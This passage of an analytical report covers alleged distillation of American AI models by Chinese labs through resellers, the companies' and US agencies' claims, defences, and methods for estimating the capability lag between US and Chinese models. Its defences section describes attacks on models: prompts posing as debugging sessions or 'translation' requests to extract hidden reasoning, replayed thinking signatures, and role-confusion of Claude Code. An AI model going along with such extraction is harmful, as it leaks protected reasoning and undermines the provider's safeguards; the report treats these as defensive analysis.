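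| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

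These totals cover more than training examples. Anthropic labels each September total as the scale of "distillation attacks", but it also says that most of Z.ai's exchanges cleaned up text Z.ai had already collected, that some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's answered paying customers, and that Alibaba's engineers used Claude to help build their training systems. All of this would break Anthropic's rules and could help a competitor, but a reader can't tell how many of the 151 million replies ended up in Qwen's training data.

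It is also hard to say how fast the practice grew. DeepSeek's total rose about eightyfold between the February and September disclosures. But Anthropic had strengthened its detection in the meantime, and it never said what period the February figure covered.

### OpenAI, Google and the earlier complaints

In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on February 12, eleven days before Anthropic's first post, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers". Reuters' *OpenAI claims China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling U.S. models* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically. Bloomberg's account, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, adds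 that OpenAI saw networks of unauthorised resellers, and that most of the activity came from China, with some occasionally from Russia. Neither article gives the number of accounts or exchanges. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo.

Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

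Google's threat researchers found similar attempts on Gemini and an increase in such attacks over the previous year. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that one case involved 100,000 queries, a tiny number compared with Anthropic's. Mahmood told Congress in April that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also accused Chinese companies. Nearly all the detail, however, comes from Anthropic.

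### Access through resellers

A developer in Beijing who wants to use Claude can't open an account directly, but can pay a reseller, known in the trade as a transfer station. The developer sends a request to the reseller's server, which removes identifying information and forwards the request through one of thousands of accounts. Anthropic sees only an account that appears to be in, for example, Singapore or Japan. The answer returns by the same route. If Anthropic bans that account, the reseller's software switches to another.

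SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these services often charge a fraction of the official price. They can do so partly because of how they get their accounts. Anthropic says they use false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among many developers.

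Spreading the traffic makes each account look unremarkable, so the operation becomes visible only when somebody notices that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. If Alibaba's operators had divided the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter evenly among 25,000 accounts, each would have made about 26 requests a day, which an office worker could easily match. Moonshot relayed requests through 5,380 accounts, at an average of under six a day per account.

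Resellers also have many customers who aren't training anything. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warns that a relay's presence doesn't prove that every customer is distilling. Anthropic's September report describes one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application for virus research. The report also describes a Chinese app studio that bought access from resellers to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks, more than 15 times DeepSeek's February total.

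High volume through a Chinese reseller is therefore poor evidence of distillation. The content of the requests is much better, because a lab has few other reasons to make Claude write out its reasoning between tags, in the same format, millions of times a day. But the model's developer still has to work out which lab is responsible, and labs often use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accuracy of its total for Alibaba depends on how it separated the labs' requests, and it hasn't published that method.

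### How far to trust the companies

Anthropic says it made its attributions with "high confidence". In February it said it had based them on matching internet addresses, metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors, but it hasn't released the underlying records. For the dating-app network, Anthropic published web domains, a server address and the names of apps, so outsiders could check some of its claims. For the distillation campaigns, it gave totals, methods and a few sample prompts. It says MiniMax resells Claude through a shell company, which it doesn't name.

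The companies have decent reasons for this secrecy. Publishing the signals would show distillers which ones to remove, and the logs contain other people's private data. But outsiders can't check the numbers as a result, and SCSP rightly labels them provider-reported allegations.

The companies also have a lot to gain. The Straits Times points out that cheap or free Chinese models threaten their business. In the June letter, which reached the senators a day before a hearing, Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs and close loopholes in the chip rules. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it had long supported.

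Many people reacted with scorn rather than disbelief. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train Claude. American developers also train on competitors' outputs. According to Engadget, Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. These examples weaken the American companies' moral complaint, but they have no bearing on whether the Chinese campaigns took place.

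The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and neither did Alibaba about the June letter. Silence isn't an admission, particularly from companies that may face sanctions, and Lizzi C. Lee told The Korea Times in September that these were "still contested allegations". But Anthropic's claims refer to individual researchers, senior staff and particular product launches, which is specific enough to be embarrassing if they were false. Several American competitors have reported the same behaviour. It seems very likely that large campaigns took place, but Anthropic's totals for each company are much less certain.

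### The government's findings

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, another Shanghai developer. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

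The advisory lists the American models each company used and what the company was trying to learn from them. Moonshot allegedly took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and used GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. StepFun wanted coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. By mid-2026, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

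The agencies' advisory provides some of the independent confirmation that Anthropic's figures lack. It covers four American developers, including three whose servers Anthropic can't see. But parts of the advisory, including the story of MiniMax changing targets within 24 hours, repeat what companies had already published, so those parts aren't separate evidence.

Some of the lists also contain mistakes, or at least need more explanation. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train V3 and R1, and they describe R1 as released in early 2025. At least eight of the 12, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. But they also use the alleged distillation to dispute the $5.6 million training cost of the original V3, which none of those eight models could have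 influenced. And they say the campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

The list of 18 models for Moonshot has similar problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run without an account. It also lists Google's image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The claim about Fable 5 is more important, and Anthropic's report, published two days later, doesn't clearly support it. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.ai's. The agencies may well have other information that readers can't check.

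The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state, saying the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness is not the same as direction, and SecureWorld adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state coordination. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

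The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. This inference is weak, because a lab may send a hundred million requests and learn little from most of the replies.

### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026, The Straits Times published a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence depends the least on American companies, because Chinese organisations wrote the documents themselves, usually without expecting them to be treated as evidence. The documents show that training on American models' outputs has spread from university experiments into industry, where companies have written software to automate the work and specialised staff prepare the training material.

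In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers and using them to train smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams with few chips because they can pay for one expensive answer to a hard question and reuse it repeatedly.

But researchers who publish their methods under their own names are quite different from operators who hide behind 25,000 false accounts. The published projects can also be tiny, like one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers there warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation. The documents make the American accusations more plausible, because they show that Chinese developers know how to use distillation and consider it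 useful, but they don't confirm any of the covert campaigns.

Reuters found Chinese government policies that encourage distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but none that tells companies to distill American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

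### Defences and their costs

Each account may look normal on its own, so providers search for groups that behave alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A single request like this is harmless, unlike tens of thousands of variations sent by hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other signs include accounts that run without pause or reach their usage limit as soon as they open. When Anthropic finds such a group, it tries to identify the organisation behind it, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

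False alarms are a serious problem even for a good detector, because honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and distillers control 25,000 of them. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 23,750 distillers' accounts and almost 50,000 honest customers' accounts. About two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

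Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. It has also tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, which distillers had often exploited. These measures make fake accounts more expensive, but they are much less useful against stolen API keys, which belong to customers who have already passed the checks. Honest users who get flagged also have to hand over documents.

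Anthropic also hides Claude's full reasoning, and distillers have worked hard to recover it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning exactly. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its reasoning into other languages. A third tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

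One method exploited thinking signatures, which Claude's API returns in place of the raw reasoning. A signature lets the service look up the reasoning when the customer sends a follow-up request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. This gave DeepSeek reasoning that it would otherwise have seen only as a summary. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before the reasoning, a common trick for exposing it. The restriction also affects honest developers. Allouah and colleagues found that a student model can still learn a meaningful amount from summaries.

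A provider can also change its model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. Researchers call this antidistillation sampling when the provider does it as the model generates each word. Suppose a model would normally give a full worked solution 80% of the time and a terse one 20% of the time, and v, an answer's value to a student model, is 2 for the full solution and 0 for the terse one. Under the e^(−λv) rule of Allouah and colleagues, with λ = 1, the full solution's share falls to about 35%, which also leaves an honest customer who wanted to understand the problem worse off.

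The agencies recommend a targeted version. For suspected distillers, providers could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style, reach correct answers by different routes, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the customer. Providers would have to keep the change secret, because a distiller who knew about it would move to another account. But The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Distillers can also recover some of the loss by training mainly on the most useful of the altered outputs.

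If one model is well protected, distillers may switch to another. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because the model's cyber safeguards kept spoiling the results. It also says Z.ai employees chose Opus 4.6 and the other American lab's model specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

That case also shows why labs want to share what they see. One company's servers received the hacking puzzles and another's received the solutions for grading, so neither company could see the whole operation. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation, though Anthropic believes antitrust rules make this harder. The agencies want cloud companies and resellers of API access to take part too. SecureWorld points out that the agencies didn't say who should organise this or what legal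 protection the participants would have.

### Conversations bought from others

A lab can avoid nearly all of these defences by buying records of other people's conversations. Resellers often save their customers' exchanges with Claude without telling them, and some sell the records. Some ordinary apps and routing services that pass requests to several models also sell such records. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, allegedly trained on transcripts it bought from such vendors.

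In this case there is no suspicious account to find, because thousands of real people asked real questions at normal hours and a normal rate, and the buyer never contacted Anthropic. Identity checks don't help when the users are who they say they are. Secretly degrading the answers doesn't work either, because the provider would have to do it to everyone. Only protections that already apply to every customer, such as summarised reasoning, reduce the value of what the buyer gets.

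A buyer of logs can't choose the questions, and many of the conversations will be trivial or repetitive. But a lab can filter them, or keep only the users' questions and send those to a strong model again, much as Xiaomi allegedly did with its own customers' sessions. Only the second method requires new requests, which a provider might detect.

MiniMax's alleged shell company would remove the need for a vendor. It offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations for training. If Anthropic is right, the customers pay for the conversations that MiniMax collects.

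American companies may also be involved in the data trade. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November 20 report that American firms were helping to supply data that trains Chinese models. An AI developer can forbid its business customers from selling their users' conversations, but it would have trouble detecting such sales.

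## How a capability gap is turned into months

Whether copied outputs have helped Chinese developers catch up depends partly on how far behind they are, which people usually express in months. Because no test measures months directly, analysts have to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number and then work out when American models reached the same number. Their choices in doing this can change the answer severalfold.

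Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on April 24, 2026, vary a lot. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), suggested three to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, estimated 2.2 months using the Artificial Analysis index.

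### Ability and difficulty

CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory (IRT). Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, p is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

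CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from a table of how each model did on each task, since it can't observe either directly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit the table best. A task gets a high difficulty if even able models usually fail it. A model that solves 60% of a hard set therefore gets a higher ability than one that solves 60% of an easy set. This lets CAISI compare models that took somewhat different tests, as long as the tests overlap.

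CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, as in chess ratings. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

### The eight-month result

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by V4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before V4.

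| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
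| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| | **Overall rating** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time.

GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds there can't be calculated. On the other eight benchmarks, its odds are well below 14 times V4's, partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. On a test with three tasks rated 400, 800 and 1200, V4 would have a 91%, 50% and 9% chance of solving them, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5's chances would be 99%, 93% and 59%, for an average of 84%. Calculated from these averages, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times V4's, even though they are 14 times V4's on every task.

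To turn the rating into months, CAISI looked for an older American model at V4's level. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and Chinese models over time, which were also roughly eight months apart.

The benchmarks in DeepSeek's report imply a much shorter lag of about two months, since V4 scored about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. Those scores may be accurate, and CAISI reproduced the one on GPQA Diamond. But V4 did much worse on some tests that DeepSeek's report left out, and CAISI had committed to its own list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

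### Objections to CAISI's tests

Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks explain the large difference in ratings. The first is PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another language. CAISI built it and keeps it private. The second is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI ran V4 on only some of these and estimated the rest of its score with IRT. The third is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

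These three benchmarks matter even more because CAISI weights each domain equally, and the hacking benchmark and the abstract-puzzle benchmark are each the only one V4 took in their domain. Together with PortBench, they make up half the total weight of V4's nine benchmarks.

PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or typical. That is a real drawback, but the main reason to keep a test private is that it stops developers from training on the answers. The hacking puzzles are public, so outsiders can check those.

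A bigger worry is that the result depends heavily on the mix of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) matched that model to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer than GPT-5. Yet GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on all seven science, mathematics and software benchmarks. Most of the difference must therefore come from the hacking tests, where GLM-5.2 did better, or from changes to the set of benchmarks, which no longer included ARC-AGI-2.

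The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also notes that the gap is widening on CAISI's chart but holding fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index.

CAISI's cost comparison is weaker than its capability result. It found that V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI had first excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks, and then those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The first exclusion makes sense because costs should be compared between similarly able models, but the second removes the competitors against which V4 would look cheapest. The comparison also omits money spent on failed attempts, because it covers only tasks that both models solved.

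### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave a difficulty to each whole benchmark instead of each task, and added a slope:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are similarly hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard, as in the three-task example.

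Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the original ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Without the slopes, the same improvement would look much larger on one test than on the other.

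The ECI's units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI point therefore means little unless we know how fast models gain points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024.

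V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), just below GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI uses its own collection of benchmarks, so the agreement between its result and CAISI's is good evidence that CAISI's private test didn't create the eight-month lag.

Neither method can fully describe a model with one number, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A Chinese model can also be closer to the frontier in one field than in another. The model that CAISI matched to GLM-5.2 overall was six months old, but the one it matched in cyber capabilities was four months old.

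### Looking backward and forward

"Months behind" usually means the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) illustrates the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking lags with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later. On those benchmarks, 4.3 months was both R1's backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag for September 2024, but nobody could have known the forward-looking lag in September. The forward-looking lag for today's best models can likewise only be forecast.

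scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. Epoch AI hadn't yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the available scores. That put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. Counting from those dates gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

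Matching a model to its nearest neighbours is easy to understand, but the result depends on when companies happen to release models. The alternative is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gave a gap of 6.1 months. This smooths out differences in release timing but can hide a real change. If K3 was a genuine leap for Chinese developers, a line fitted mostly to older models would make them look further behind than they were.

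Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, still between the same two models, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower end of that interval in early December 2025 and the upper end in mid-April 2026. The uncertainty in this score alone therefore puts K3 anywhere from about three to seven months behind.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had published a score for it only on its own version of the ECI, and scaling01 converted that score to about 161 on the ECI. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot and Z.ai were each improving faster than the national trend, and their lines reach it in late December 2026, just under nine months after the launch.

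The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one partly because Chinese models were gaining ECI points more slowly than American ones in scaling01's data. Mythos Preview was also ahead of the American trend. On Epoch AI's trend line, the American frontier would have reached 161 in mid-May, more than a month after Anthropic launched the model. A more typical American model would have given a shorter forward-looking lag.

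### When eight points make four months

Epoch AI also measured the gap between open-weight and closed models from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The best open-weight model, usually a Chinese one, trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI reported as four months. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not *significantly* better. To test significance, it randomly resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the ECI each time (bootstrapping). If the open model beats an older leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up, even if the leader is probably better.

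Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The frontier had passed that level on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By the central scores alone, K2.6 was about five months behind. If, for example, K2.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, in 6% of the samples, Epoch AI's rule would count it as level with both until GPT-5.3 Codex overtook them on February 5, and the lag would fall to two and a half months.

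Epoch AI says its average would rise from four months to six if it required the open model's central score to be higher. A gap of 7.5 points at 14 points a year comes to 6.4 months, and the remaining difference could be rounding. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate had a similar mismatch, with a 7-point gap given as three months.

Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make the lag look shorter, because a weaker model is more likely to win in some of the samples. Six months is the better figure to compare with CAISI's eight months or scaling01's estimate for K3, since neither of those uses such a rule.

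### Other sources of error

If benchmark questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, the model's score will overstate its ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, but considers their models genuinely strong.

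Private tests have their own biases, which can make the gap look too large. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to under 40%, depending on the host. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 on its own cloud servers. Some private tests have also partly leaked. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it paid for, and this access could inflate its models' scores.

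Scores also depend on how many tokens a model may use. CAISI limits each attempt on SWE-Bench Verified to 500,000 weighted tokens. It counts output tokens in full, distinct input tokens at 23%, and all input, including text the model reads repeatedly, at 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 492,000, almost the whole allowance. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer may reach the limit before it finishes.

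The limit reflects a real cost, but the software around the model also affects scores. Brand and Lambert object that CAISI and Epoch AI run programming tests with a simple loop instead of tools like Claude Code, which models are trained to use. They write that results from such setups suggest AI can't yet move an application to another programming language, even though the Bun project had already made that kind of move. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

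Differences in percentage scores can be misleading near the top of a scale. On the SMT mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 96%, so V4 failed four times as often. The same three-point difference would mean very little between 50% and 53%. As models approach 100%, a follower can appear to catch up because the leader has no room left to improve.

On the Artificial Analysis index, which also has a maximum score, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Scores are compressed near the maximum, but even after scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai were improving faster on the index than American labs. The choice of tests probably matters too, since agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3, make up 58% of the index.

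These estimates all use release dates, which may come long after a company has a working model. Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the 11-month forward-looking estimate to more than 12 months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but Epoch AI expects unreleased models to make its estimate of the gap too small, because leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

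## How far behind Chinese models have been, 2023 to 2026

Published estimates measure either the gap between the best American and best Chinese models or the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that the two usually look similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But they can differ, as in July 2024, when the strongest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the open-closed gap was therefore between American companies.

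### From GPT-4 to the end of 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese developers had no model close to it. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's ECI. The startup Baichuan's first model reached 90 that June, Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 112 in September, and Yi-34B, from the startup 01.AI, reached 117 in November. American open-weight models weren't much closer. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which the research firm SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier, scores 113.

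A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That is the longest lag in Epoch AI's US-China series, which covers 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four months.

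OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it when Epoch AI published its figures. By the end of December, the best Chinese model was therefore more than eight months behind, even though DeepSeek-R1 had convinced many people in January that the gap was almost gone.

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models' lag on its benchmarks was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. A chart by yaroslavvb seems to contradict this, because its widest gap, 9.8 months, is for DeepSeek V3, which came out less than a month before R1. Both could be right, since one good release can cut the lag sharply. But 9.8 months is also a harsh estimate, because the chart matches V3 to Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, while Epoch AI's October 2025 scores put V3 more than five points above that model.

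That September, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

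Five weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. How it compared with US models depended on the subject. It solved 56% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, while Opus 4, released over five months earlier, solved 67%. On the SMT mathematics test it scored 93%, compared with 82% for Opus 4 and 92% for GPT-5, which was released three months before it.

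In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months. The gap was about seven ECI points, roughly the difference between o3 and GPT-5. A three-month gap is hard to reconcile with the seven-month gap in the US-China series, since the two series include many of the same models. Llama 3.1 explains a little of the difference, but most of it probably comes from Epoch AI's lenient 5% rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

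### Near parity and eight months behind

Two prominent reports in spring 2026 gave very different impressions of the gap. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard of users' preferences, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

Stanford's figure measures which model's replies people prefer. On this kind of leaderboard, a user types a question, sees two anonymous replies and votes for one, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and users would prefer its reply about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

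Many models answer ordinary questions well, so votes on a preference leaderboard also depend on tone and layout, which misled the raters in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study. Two models can therefore score about the same even when one is much better at hard tasks.

CAISI estimated how long ago American companies had a model as capable as V4 Pro, using tests that included hacking puzzles and rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's and Stanford's findings can both be true of the same two models. If both models write good emails but only one can rewrite a large program, voters will rate them almost equally, even though the weaker one may be most of a year behind.

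Eight months may also overstate how far behind China's best model was at the time. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and Epoch AI scores K2.6 2.4 points higher, which put it about five months behind. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) also gave K2.6 the higher score, 54 points to V4 Pro's 52, while GPT-5.5 led with 60.

The consulting firm RedMonk focuses less on who leads than on when a model becomes good enough for practical work. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that RedMonk used the new Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one marker of that level. It judged that open-weight models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest, a delay of five to eight months. For a company choosing a model for routine programming, that delay may no longer matter.

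### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. It had 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its index with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

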